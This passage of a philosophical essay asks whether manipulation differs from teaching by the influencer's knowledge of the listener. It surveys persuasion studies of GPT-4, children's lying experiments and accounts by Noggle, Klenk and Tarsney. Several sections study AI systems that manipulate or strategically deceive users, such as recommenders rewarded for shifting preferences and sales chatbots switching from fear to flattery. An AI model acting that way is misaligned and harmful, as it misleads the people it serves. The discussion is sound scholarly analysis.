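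One study suggests a larger role for personalisation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short debates with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds of a participant agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human without it.

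That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it is a better test of personalisation, and the original paper reported a significant advantage there too. But *Author Correction* (2026) reports a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personalisation raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. The study was too small to tell whether personalisation helped a lot or not at all. Human debaters with the same information did no better than those without it.

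In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had earlier warned against reading too much into null results. Their own study had found no benefit from fitting political messages to people's demographic details, but they expected that one might appear with newer models or other methods.

Recent work has not settled whether personalising messages makes them more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages fitted to a person's personality or values can beat generic ones, but that other large studies find little gain over a good generic instruction. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that studies may disagree because they personalise in different ways. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) distinguishes matching a person's communication style from choosing arguments to suit their background and values.

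How much a fact about someone helps to persuade them probably depends on the kind of fact. Knowing their age or party seems to help little with a political argument, but knowing how much they understand may help far more, as it did with the financial arguments that Ross and colleagues tested. Teachers also need that kind of fact most, so a developer who withheld it to weaken a manipulator would weaken the teacher too.

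### Giving children the knowledge

Researchers can add to a person's understanding of other minds, but they cannot easily remove it. Ding and colleagues (2015) did this with 3-year-olds in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the game they used. While the researcher wasn't looking, a child hid a candy under one of two cups. The researcher then asked where the candy was and checked only the cup the child pointed to, so the child could keep the candy only by pointing to the wrong cup. Ten candies earned the child a favourite sticker.

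The study continued with 42 children who had told the truth all ten times. Over six sessions, some learned that people can believe different things. For example, they saw that a pencil box held something other than pencils, and then had to work out what someone who had not looked inside would expect to find. The other children practised a different kind of reasoning. Afterwards, the children who had learned about beliefs were more likely than the others to lie in the game, and the difference lasted for more than a month.

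These children already had a reason to lie, because lying was the only way to win the sticker. The training improved their understanding of other minds without changing that incentive, and many of them then began to lie. This supports the idea behind withholding, which is that ignorance of other minds may be what keeps a system from deceiving when it has something to gain.

People can also use the same kind of understanding for kinder purposes. *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 66 children aged 9 and 10 who had admitted that a gift disappointed them. Half of them spent four sessions discussing stories about misunderstandings, persuasion and bluffing. Two weeks later, these children were more likely than the others to say politely that they liked a disappointing gift, but the effect had faded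 after six months. The sessions covered what a character could say to change another character's mind, so the children may have learned some technique as well as understanding.

Neither experiment compares lying with teaching, because a polite lie is still a lie. Gao and colleagues cite two reviews that found only small associations between understanding minds and lying. One of those reviews found that the association was about the same size for kind lies as for selfish ones.

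It is also somewhat unclear which part of understanding other minds matters for lying. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying*, tested 97 young children three times, about four months apart. Knowing that people want different things predicted how the children's lying developed, and so did knowing that people can know only what they have had the chance to find out. A grasp of false beliefs, which the pencil-box lesson teaches, did not predict it.

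How adults use their knowledge of emotions seems to depend on their character. Côté, DeCelles and colleagues (2011), in *The Jekyll and Hyde of emotional intelligence*, measured how much people knew about managing emotions. In an experiment where people's own interest conflicted with the group's, those who cared more about being moral tended to behave more generously, and this link was stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions. In a separate study, people who were more willing to use others for their own ends tended to do more harm to their colleagues, and this link was also stronger among those who knew more.

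These are associations in two different groups of people, and the researchers did not give anyone the knowledge or the motive. But the pattern is what we should expect if step 4 is right. People who already tended to harm their colleagues did so more if they had knowledge about emotions, though the knowledge did not make people good or bad.

### Whether chatbots teach and mislead with the same model

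A chatbot that raises belief as much as it lowers it may not use the same knowledge of the listener both times. It might explain things to one person with that person's misunderstandings in mind, and simply overwhelm another with invented facts. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* reports that models can persuade without planning around a causal model of the listener. They might still use something like one when they teach.

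Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* A learner moves down through a network of circles worth different numbers of points, but knows only some of the connections between them. The teacher knows every connection, sees one route the learner took, and may reveal one connection to help the learner score more next time.

In one example from the instructions, the learner visits circles worth 2, 1 and 1 points, scoring 4 in total. The middle circle also connects to a circle worth 3 points. A learner who knew about that connection would have used it, so the teacher can infer that this learner does not know about it. Revealing it raises the score to 6. Revealing a connection from the same circle to one worth 0 points would not raise the score.

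An ideal teacher works out how much each possible connection $x$ would help, given the route $\zeta$ that the learner took:

$$U(x;\zeta)=\sum_{T}P(T\mid\zeta)\,\big[V(T\cup\{x\})-V(T)\big].$$

Here $T$ is a set of connections the learner might know, and $P(T\mid\zeta)$ is the probability, given the route $\zeta$, that the learner knows exactly those connections. $V(T)$ is the best score the learner could get by using them. The teacher averages the improvement across every set $T$ the learner might know, so $P(T\mid\zeta)$ is its model of the learner.

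The researchers compared the choices of twelve language models with this formula and with simpler rules, such as revealing the connection between the most valuable circles. The formula fit most models' choices best. People were more mixed, with some reasoning about the learner and others using a simpler rule.

This does not prove that the models explicitly represent what the learner knows. As Harootonian and colleagues point out, a model could have learned a complicated shortcut that usually gives the same answers. In the example above, even the simple rule about valuable circles gives the right connection.

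Another of their results gives some reason for caution, because it suggests that a model that can describe what a learner is missing may not use that description when it decides what to say. They asked the models to list three connections that the learner probably did not know, and then to choose what to teach. The same exercise had improved people's teaching. The models made sensible lists, but they did not reliably teach better afterwards, and some taught worse.

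The researchers asked the models only to help the learner. Testing whether the models can mislead would require changing the game as well as the instruction, because one more true connection can never lower the best score available to a learner who plans perfectly. A hostile teacher would have to invent a connection. The formula could then help show whether the teacher chose that lie by working out what the learner did not know.

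## Drawing the line by the means used

According to step 2 of the argument, philosophers distinguish manipulation from teaching by means, aims or respect, not by what the influencer knows about the listener. Accounts based on means distinguish them by how the influence works on the listener. Each comparison below describes two ways of advising a client, and the adviser knows the same things about the client in both.

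### Influence the listener does not notice

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them, this means influencing people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and could not easily become aware of. The client in the dishonest meeting hears every word about the crash but doesn't notice that the adviser brought it up to frighten them. An adviser who says "you seem worried about last year, so let's look at it next to the last thirty" hides nothing, so this account counts the dishonest sale as manipulation but not the lesson.

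Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, points out that on this view manipulation has to stay hidden. If a sharper client sees what the adviser is doing and buys the product anyway, the adviser has only attempted manipulation, despite earning the same commission. So manipulation here depends on whether the listener knows about the influence, not on how much the influencer knows about the listener.

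Klenk thinks the view that manipulation must be hidden is attractive because it distinguishes manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. When someone influences another person openly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence if the other person goes along willingly, and it looks like coercion if they go along unwillingly.

Klenk nevertheless rejects the account, because some manipulation is open. People often know that someone is trying to make them feel guilty. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses a television advertisement from the 1964 American election that showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and hinted that Barry Goldwater would start a war. Viewers almost certainly knew it was meant to frighten them, yet writers often treat it as a standard example of manipulation. The adviser does something similar on a smaller scale,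 and it is not clear that the sale would become acceptable if the client noticed.

One possible repair is to require that the influencer's intention be hidden, even if the influence is not. This fits an adviser who poses as neutral while wanting the sale, but not a teenager nagging for a phone, because the teenager's intention is obvious.

Some unnoticed influences seem harmless. Klenk mentions a nurse who helps with an operation. The earlier example of the geologist is another case, since students may never notice how carefully their teacher chose the rocks. A defender of the account could reply that the geologist would happily explain the choice, so the students could easily become aware of it. I think that reading of the definition is right, but it makes the account depend heavily on what counts as "easily".

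### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) gave an account of manipulation under which a guilt trip can be wrong even when its target sees it coming. He compared belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting, and defined manipulation as trying to move one away from that setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should pay attention to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

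The dishonest adviser does this without saying anything false, by making the client pay more attention to the crash, and feel more afraid, than the adviser thinks is warranted. Noggle gives a very similar example, in which Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she might lose her job so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully. The honest adviser also directs the client's attention, but away from a single bad year and towards the long-run figures.

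On this account, a list of manipulative tactics isn't enough to tell whether someone is manipulating. A vivid description of starving children might be manipulation or fair moral persuasion, depending on whether the speaker thinks the sadness it causes is appropriate. Akbulut and colleagues counted appeals to fear and guilt in their experiments, but those counts alone would not distinguish the two.

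Even giving someone useful information can be manipulative. In a case that Noggle adapts from a referee, two people are competing for the affection of a third. One of them is a chemist who annoys the third by brooding about work over dinner. The rival mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing that this will start the chemist brooding. The chemist may be grateful for the news, but the rival has still manipulated the chemist.

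Noggle chose the influencer's idea of the ideal setting as the standard. This matches how people think about lying, since someone who says what they believe to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. It also means that a sincere influencer does not manipulate, so any of the Boston advisers who believed in the funds they recommended were giving honest but bad advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which such an adviser could manipulate without realising it.

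Noggle's account is therefore only partly about means. The influence's effect on the listener's state of mind matters, but the influencer's intention determines whether that effect counts as a change for the worse.

Its main difficulty is that some manipulation does not trick anyone. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of Taylor, who hates drinking but has found a cheap room in a fraternity where everyone drinks heavily, and feels obliged to join in to keep the room. Taylor may be right about what the others expect. In another example, Mark tells his wife that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the food he has cooked, and he can do this without wanting her to believe anything false.

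Klenk also describes a politician who wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting the environment, although she does not care about it. Klenk thinks the politician manipulates the voters. This is less convincing, because the voters now have good reasons for a sound conclusion and can check them. A bored teacher who gives a clear lesson only for the salary has not manipulated the class. People who feel that the politician did something wrong are probably objecting to her motive, since her arguments are good.

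### Pressure

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but agrees to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could still refuse, though it would be awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King counted cases like this, which fall between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

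This answers the puzzle about open influence. The patient knows exactly what the doctor is doing and is neither persuaded nor forced, but there is still something to object to.

The account doesn't condemn the adviser's original sale, because the adviser does nothing to make refusing unpleasant. The client fears the market, not the adviser. But suppose the adviser also knows that this client hates disappointing people. The account would condemn using that knowledge to press for the sale, by sighing about the hours spent on the paperwork and turning cold when the client hesitates. The adviser could instead use it to make refusing easier, by suggesting that the client take the papers home and saying that nobody will mind if the answer is no.

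Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as one kind of manipulation among others. It can't be the only kind, because Iago in *Othello* convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful without threatening him. Some pressure isn't manipulative at all. Library fines put pressure on readers without coercing them, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow counted pressure as manipulative only if it was aimed at a supposed weakness in the target, which would exclude library fines.

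### Framing and nudges

A *nudge* is a deliberate, subtle change in how someone presents a choice, made to help people choose better without forcing them. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who thinks the operation is best might therefore give the survival rate rather than the death rate. The table compares this with other cases.

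| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Trickery (Noggle's 1996 version) | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser talks about a crash to frighten a client | Yes, if the client doesn't notice | Yes | No |
| A friend tries to make someone feel guiltier than the friend thinks is fair | No, if it is obvious | Yes | Perhaps |
| A teenager nags for a phone | No | No | Yes |
| A surgeon says "90% survive" because it sounds better | Yes, if the patient doesn't notice its effect | Only if the surgeon thinks it will leave the patient too confident | No |
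| An applicant dresses up for an interview | No, because employers expect it | Only if the applicant wants the employer to believe something false | No |

If the surgeon thinks that patients who hear "10% die" become more frightened than they should, the surgeon is trying to give the patient a more fitting emotion. That isn't manipulation on Noggle's 1996 account, but it still is on the hidden-influence account, because the patient doesn't know that the wording affected the decision.

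Some defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other, and that even a surgeon who gives both has to give one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a good reply. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into one another, but it doesn't follow that a passenger on the way to a job interview may deliberately bump a rival candidate out of the door. The surgeon could also tell the patient that people often choose differently depending on the wording, which would make the influence open and probably weaken it.

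Klenk argues against the trickery account with the example of a school cafeteria whose manager puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. Klenk considers this manipulative. But the manager only wants the pupils to eat well, and doesn't care whether they choose for good reasons or bad ones. Any faulty reasoning is a side effect, so the trickery account doesn't count the case as manipulation. People who think the cafeteria is harmless will see that as a point in the account's favour.

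### Trickery or pressure

Some clear cases of manipulation involve trickery but not pressure, and others involve pressure but not trickery, so several philosophers count an influence as manipulative if it works by either. This covers both the adviser who frightens the client and the adviser who sulks.

It also fits a case from Rudinow that Noggle retells. A man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later the police, having "talked him down", bring him back and suggest the clinic keep him for observation. Smith has tricked the police, but he told the officer what he was going to do. He got his way with the officer by changing the situation so that refusing was no longer realistic.

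The usual objection to joining two accounts of manipulation with "or" is that this doesn't explain why the same word applies to both. The word may simply cover two different things, as "jade" names two different minerals and can't be properly defined without an "or". But it would be disappointing to settle for this before looking for something the two kinds of manipulation share.

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle suggests that pressure and trickery both work by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery causes a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. Pressure, he argues, works only if the target acts from weakness of will, doing something they judge not to be best. For example, a parent who gives in to nagging and buys a phone still thinks that buying it is a bad idea. Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) develops this account into a general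 theory.

But a parent might reasonably decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, and Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient might be right to value the doctor's goodwill. Neither would then be making a mistake. Noggle could say that these people have made a bargain and nobody has manipulated them. But the worse the nagging gets, the more sense it makes to give in, so on this view relentless nagging would be less manipulative than mild nagging, which seems backwards.

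Others doubt that a definition is possible. Shlomo Cohen, who also published a book on manipulation in 2025, thinks cases resemble clear examples to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though no set of conditions settles exactly what counts as one. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) proposes that trickery and hidden influence both fail to respect people's capacity to reflect and choose, which moves the question from means to respect. The dispute continues in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, where De Marco and Davies, in *Manipulation*, introduce a debate between Noggle and Cohen, with comments from four other authors due in March 2027.

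### A false figure that leaves a true belief

The client who halves any fee they are quoted is a hard case for all these accounts. The fund charges 2%, so the adviser says 4% to make the client believe 2%. The adviser means well and the client ends up with a true belief, but the statement is false.

The hidden-influence account counts this as manipulation, because the client doesn't know that the adviser has doubled the figure and the method would stop working if the adviser explained it. Noggle's 1996 account does not, because the adviser is trying to make the client's belief more accurate. Oddly, it isn't a lie by his definition either, since a liar must want the listener to believe what he says, and the adviser doesn't want the client to believe 4%. The adviser also applies no pressure, so the combined view doesn't count it as manipulation.

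Even if the adviser has not manipulated the client, this isn't teaching, because the client has no good way to check the belief. If the client looks at the fund's documents, which give the fee as 2%, the client will either halve that figure too or decide that the adviser lied.

### What the influencer has to know

These accounts differ on the surgeon and the false figure, but under each of them, one adviser could manipulate a client while another with the same knowledge of the client does not. Step 3 relies only on this point of agreement. Knowing a great deal about someone is not manipulation in itself under any of the accounts.

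Noggle's 1996 account comes closest to making knowledge of people matter. An adviser can't try to make a client more afraid than is warranted without some idea of how afraid the client already is and what would increase that fear. An AI with no model of people therefore couldn't trick anyone in Noggle's sense, although it could still say false things. But an adviser needs the same knowledge to try to calm the client down, so an AI without it couldn't do that either.

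Pressure can work without any information about the person being pressured. For example, an app can wear people down by repeating the same demand for payment every ten minutes.

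## Drawing the line by the aim pursued

People who say that manipulators have bad aims may mean that the influence serves the wrong person's interest, as when an adviser sells a fund for the commission. Or they may mean that the influencer wants to make the listener's thinking worse, as when an adviser wants a client to feel more afraid than the facts warrant. The adviser who brings up a crash to sell an expensive product has both aims, so that example can't show which one matters.

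### Whose interest the influence serves

Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition of manipulation includes the listener's interest. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulator directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them, "in ways typically not in her self-interest" or probably not in her interest on that occasion. Klenk reads this as Noggle's trickery account plus a condition about self-interest.

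In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), Robert Goodin looks to the listener's will rather than their interest. He asks whether the influence is deceptive and whether it is "contrary to the putative will of those subject to it", meaning what they would presumably want. A person's will can differ from their interest. For example, an adviser who tricks a client out of a reckless bet the client badly wants to make acts in the client's interest but against their will.

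An adviser can also manipulate a client out of kindness. For example, the client might want to sell the cheap fund after its bad year and buy the product that charges 2%. After failing to convince the client that this is a mistake, the adviser invents a large penalty for selling. The client keeps the cheap fund and retires much better off.

Most people would say that the adviser manipulated the client. Barnhill's definition can cover this case, but only because of the word "typically". False beliefs about one's savings usually do harm, even if this one did not. Goodin's second question is harder to answer, because the client presumably wants both a comfortable retirement and advisers who do not invent penalties. If the second wish counts, almost any deception is against the listener's will, and Goodin's test becomes little more than a test for deception.

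A good aim can sometimes justify manipulation, but it doesn't turn it into teaching. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. In one of its examples, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and someone manipulates her into keeping to her decision. This may be the right thing to do, but an honest way would still have been better. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that even a manipulator like this imposes an aim on the other person, namely that she should get what she was pursuing.

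The opposite case is a selfish teacher, such as an adviser who charges by the hour, finds clients tedious, and explains the long-run figures only because satisfied clients recommend the firm. The client still learns why one bad year matters so little and can check the figures at home. In a similar example from Klenk, a marketer puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine. The marketer can avoid manipulating passers-by without caring about them. If honest influence required such care, most paid teaching would be suspect.

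Nor does kindness make someone a teacher, since an adviser who says only "trust me, stay invested" may be very fond of the client.

### What the influencer wants the listener to think

The other type of aim gives the expected answer in both cases. The kind manipulator wants the client to believe in a penalty that does not exist, and the selfish teacher wants the client to understand the figures. The table shows four things the same adviser could do with the same knowledge of the client.

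| | Wants the client to understand | Wants the client to get something wrong |
|---|---|---|
| For the client's good | Explains the figures out of concern | Invents a penalty so that the client keeps the cheap fund |
| For the adviser's gain | Explains the figures for a fee | Talks up a crash to sell the 2% product |

The two cases on the left are teaching and the two on the right are manipulation, regardless of who benefits. Noggle's 1996 account relies on this kind of aim, so he can say, as Aristotle does about sophists, that equally able speakers fall on different sides of the line.

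But some people seem to manipulate without wanting anyone to get anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example by Kate Manne in which Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she feels, neglect her. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend to. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how.

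A reckless adviser might talk about crashes because clients tend to buy after hearing about them, without ever considering how afraid those clients ought to be. This adviser isn't trying to make anyone more afraid than is warranted, so Noggle's 1996 account doesn't count the sale as manipulation. That seems too lenient, and the same problem arises with an AI system that has learned which messages work.

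### Finding an aim in an AI

One response is to look for the aim outside the AI system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests considering what the designers intended, what the product is for, what the user intends, or what effects someone could have foreseen. These can differ. The designers of a bank's chatbot may want satisfied customers, while the bank runs it to sell funds and the user only wants advice. Foreseeability is also closer to a test for negligence than for intention.

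The impression a chatbot makes is a poor guide to its aim, because it can sound caring whatever its training rewarded. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that such systems invite people to treat their output as if an agent with intentions had produced it, even when those people don't believe the system understands anything.

Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger, in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, divide the problem into incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes, such as this one for a system that recommends posts:

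$$\text{recommendation}\ \to\ \text{user's later preferences}\ \to\ \text{later reward}$$

A recommender system can affect its later reward by changing what the user prefers, so it has an incentive to do so. If it is rewarded for the total time people spend on a site, it may gain by making them easier to keep there. Training that counts rewards over a longer period gives more scope for this, since no single recommendation can make someone addicted. A language model can also learn manipulation by imitating text that contains it, so researchers have to examine the training data as well as the reward.

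Capability affects incentives too. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a system that can hardly influence people has little to gain by trying, while one that can influence them easily often has an incentive to do so. Their example of a system that chooses mathematics exercises shows why capability still doesn't mark the line. The system's reward depends on how well students learn, so it has an incentive to change what they believe, and it would be useless without one. It could have the same model of people as a system that maximises time on a site, and the same power to change them, but its reward measures learning rather than time spent. Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence on people as manipulation, but that definition would include all good tutoring.

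A system may never act on an incentive, perhaps because it had too little training to discover the behaviour that is rewarded. Carroll and colleagues therefore add the criterion of *intent*. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This separates a system that reliably manipulates people from one that does so once while trying out behaviours at random. They emphasise that using the word implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible.

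Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but one idea is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it adapts. Suppose appeals to fear stop working on clients and a sales chatbot, given the chance to learn this, switches to flattery. That would suggest it was planning for the sale. One definition Carroll and colleagues discuss also requires the system to foresee the result of its action. By that definition, an AI with no model of people could not intend to manipulate or teach anyone.

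*Covertness* concerns the means, and has the same problems as the hidden-influence account. *Harm* raises again the question of what is in the listener's interest. By one definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it, but it is hard to say what "without it" means for a system people use every day. Comparing users with how they were before doesn't work, because people also change when they learn the news. Comparing them with how they would have developed without the system requires deciding what they would have seen instead, which could be random posts, posts in chronological order, or a competitor's recommendations.

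Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people what they want, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking would be a way to find out what Goodin's test has to presume. Some value judgments would remain, since a company may profit from ignoring the answers and some people may have wishes that nobody should help them fulfil.

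Two systems with the same capability could differ in incentive, intent, covertness and harm, so none of these four criteria draws the line by capability. But *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, treats capability as a precondition: deception occurs when a system has both an incentive and sufficient capability, and outside conditions trigger it. The survey divides this capability into perception, planning and performing. A system that lacked any of these might be unable to deceive, but a good tutor also needs all three.

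### Not caring about reasons

According to Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), manipulation is influence that aims to be effective but whose method was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the listener. This fits the adviser who talks about crashes simply because it works. Revealing reasons means helping people see what counts for or against a choice and respond to it. Both feelings and arguments can do this.

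Klenk used to call manipulators "careless" and now calls them "indifferent", because many of them plan with great care. They are careless only about whether the listener comes to see the reasons. On Klenk's account, manipulation does not require an intent to mislead. Both the adviser who has never wondered how afraid clients should be and the kind adviser who invented the penalty count as manipulators, because each chose a method for its effect.

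The selfish teacher is a harder case. Klenk does not require the persuader to care about the client's welfare, but in *Interpersonal Manipulation* a persuader has to want to reveal reasons for its own sake. An adviser who explains the figures only for the fee fails that condition, even though the client learns exactly what a devoted teacher would have taught. This seems too strict. It is more plausible that the adviser was trying to make the client understand, and that the motive for doing so doesn't matter.

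For an AI, Klenk replaces the influencer's intention with the function of the method. If a "watch next video" button is there to keep people watching, and not to show them any reason to watch, it is manipulative regardless of anyone's intention. The account also covers Hackenburg and colleagues' method of sending whichever draft reply is expected to change belief the most. The chosen reply may be true and give good reasons, but the method doesn't select it for those qualities. A developer could keep the same chatbot and the same knowledge of people but rank the replies by how well users can explain the evidence afterwards. That would be much closer to teaching, so on Klenk's account capability again does not mark the line.

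Klenk admits that the account may count too much as manipulation. A system that only predicts the next piece of text does not aim to reveal reasons to anyone, so perhaps everything it writes to influence people is manipulative. The account would then fail to distinguish a good tutor from a fraudster built on the same model.

Drawing the line by aim is also hard in practice, because the words alone often don't show whether someone is manipulating. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint. Klenk suggests working out what the system would have said to the same user if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and comparing that with what it did say. A large gap would be a sign of indifference.

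Anyone who applies this test needs to know something about the user, because an explanation that helps one person may mean nothing to another. An adviser who reads every client the same script because it gets signatures, and never asks what any of them understand, can manipulate people while knowing almost nothing about them. If the adviser began to care whether clients saw the reasons, the first step would be to find out what each of them found confusing. That knowledge wouldn't be enough by itself, because an adviser who had it and still cared only about signatures would use it to write a script that got more of them.

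*Interpersonal Manipulation* goes further and seems to make whether someone manipulates depend partly on what they know. Besides the condition about what the influencer cares about, it requires that the chosen method actually reveal reasons to the listener. Failing either condition is enough for manipulation. Read literally, this implies that a well-meaning adviser manipulates a client by showing them a chart without knowing that they can't read charts. The 2024 definition avoids that result because it mentions only the aim. By that definition, withholding information about users from an AI would not in itself make the AI manipulative, because being unable to find out what someone understands is different from not caring.

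### Judging by the effects

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, but a system that persuades voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous either way. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) therefore judges a statement by its effect on the listener, not by the speaker's aim.

A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those they would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*, in which they have seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think about it. The conditions are only semi-ideal because the listener may still reason badly. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the listener's behaviour further from what they would endorse under the same conditions.

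For example, suppose a client thinks there is a 50% chance that the cheap fund will beat the 2% product over twenty years, and would say 70% under semi-ideal conditions. A message that moves the client to 60% is not deceptive, but one that moves the client to 40% is. A message that moves the client to 95% is also deceptive, because it leaves the client 25 points from 70% instead of 20.

Tarsney uses the listener's own informed view as the standard so that developers don't decide what people should believe. An AI that had to bring people's beliefs into line with the evidence might hide facts about vaccine side effects so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney rejects hiding facts in this way as paternalistic.

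The definitions don't rule out all paternalism, however. Inventing the penalty is deceptive about whether one exists, but it is not manipulative with respect to the client's choice if the client would agree under semi-ideal conditions that keeping the cheap fund was better. An adviser who got the same result by nagging would be neither deceptive nor manipulative. Tarsney accepts that people can choose wisely without deliberating, for instance by trusting a reliable adviser, but giving in to nagging is not much like that.

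Tarsney's account draws the line by effects rather than by means, aims or respect, so the list in step 2 of the argument is incomplete. Adding effects to the list fixes this, because the argument requires only that each account draw the line by something other than the influencer's knowledge. Step 3 still holds, since an adviser could use the same knowledge of a client to move the client's beliefs in either direction.

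Step 4 needs more care. Two dishonest advisers may have the same aim, but if one is so clumsy that no client believes them, only the other misleads anyone. Lack of knowledge can also make an honest adviser deceptive. For example, the client who halves any fee figure they are told might start by guessing that the fund charges 1.5%. If the adviser truthfully says 2%, the client will then believe 1%, which is further from the truth. An adviser who knew about the habit could have explained it to the client before giving the figure.

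So on Tarsney's account, capability can decide which side of the line a particular statement falls on. But step 4 only has to mean that a high level of capability doesn't by itself make a system a manipulator, which is still true.

Tarsney's definitions are testable in principle. Researchers could record what people believe at the start, after talking to an AI, and after a long and well-informed inquiry. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours for a single model, and developers can easily produce many variants of each one.

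In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger (2026) objects that definitions based on behaviour include simple, fairly harmless cases along with the dangerous ones, and give little help to researchers who look for deception inside a model. Berger proposes a minimal kind of belief and desire, which any system has if its internal states guide its behaviour in the right way. Even a thermostat has such beliefs and desires, though they can be about almost nothing. By Berger's definition, an AI strategically deceives someone if it causes them to have a false belief, itself believes the opposite, and acts as it does because it wants them to have that belief and believes that acting this way will produce it.

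The last part requires a model of the listener, but having one does not make a system a deceiver. The client who was told 2% and believed 1% was misled by Tarsney's standard, but the adviser would not be a strategic deceiver under Berger's definition. The two definitions may suit different purposes. Tarsney allows that a system that intends to deceive might mislead people in a wider range of circumstances than one that does not. That is a reason to look for the beliefs and desires in Berger's definition when predicting what a system will do next.

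## Respect for the listener's reason, and whether knowledge ever decides

The adviser who frightens a client into buying the 2% product uses a dishonest method and wants the client to get something wrong. Many philosophers think both faults come from a failure to respect the client's ability to reason. On their accounts, whether someone is teaching or manipulating depends on how they treat the other person's ability to reason.

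### Bypassing and damaging reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ordinary manipulation rarely bypasses reason altogether, contrary to the simplest account of it. A frightened client still compares products, does sums and decides what to buy. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example of bypassing reason if it worked as well as people imagine.

In Joseph Raz's looser version, manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This fits the adviser, because the cheap fund is still available on the same terms. It is harder to say what counts as perverting a decision. If every non-rational influence counts, so does a graphic warning about texting while driving, which may tell drivers nothing new. An appeal to the Golden Rule would also count if it works by getting someone to imagine how another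 person feels.

Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some of it, intentionally uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. On this view, the graphic warning is harmless if drivers usually think too little about the danger. The adviser's talk about a crash is manipulative because this client already gives losses too much weight. The same talk might improve the thinking of a client who believed that shares never fall.

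Massimo Renzo (2025) denies that manipulation bypasses reason. On his account, a manipulator deliberately interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that the person either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The kind adviser who invented a penalty for selling manipulated the client in the second way. The client was right to keep the cheap fund, but kept it to avoid a penalty that did not exist. The trick depended on the client reasoning well, since someone who couldn't weigh a penalty against a gain would have sold anyway.

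The main worry raised in the encyclopedia about accounts like Renzo's is that they leave open which reasons matter. Suppose a client wants a fund run by a church and wrongly believes that this one is. The adviser knows it isn't but says nothing. Buying the fund makes sense given what the client believes, but not given the facts. Only judging the decision by the facts shows that anything has gone wrong with it.

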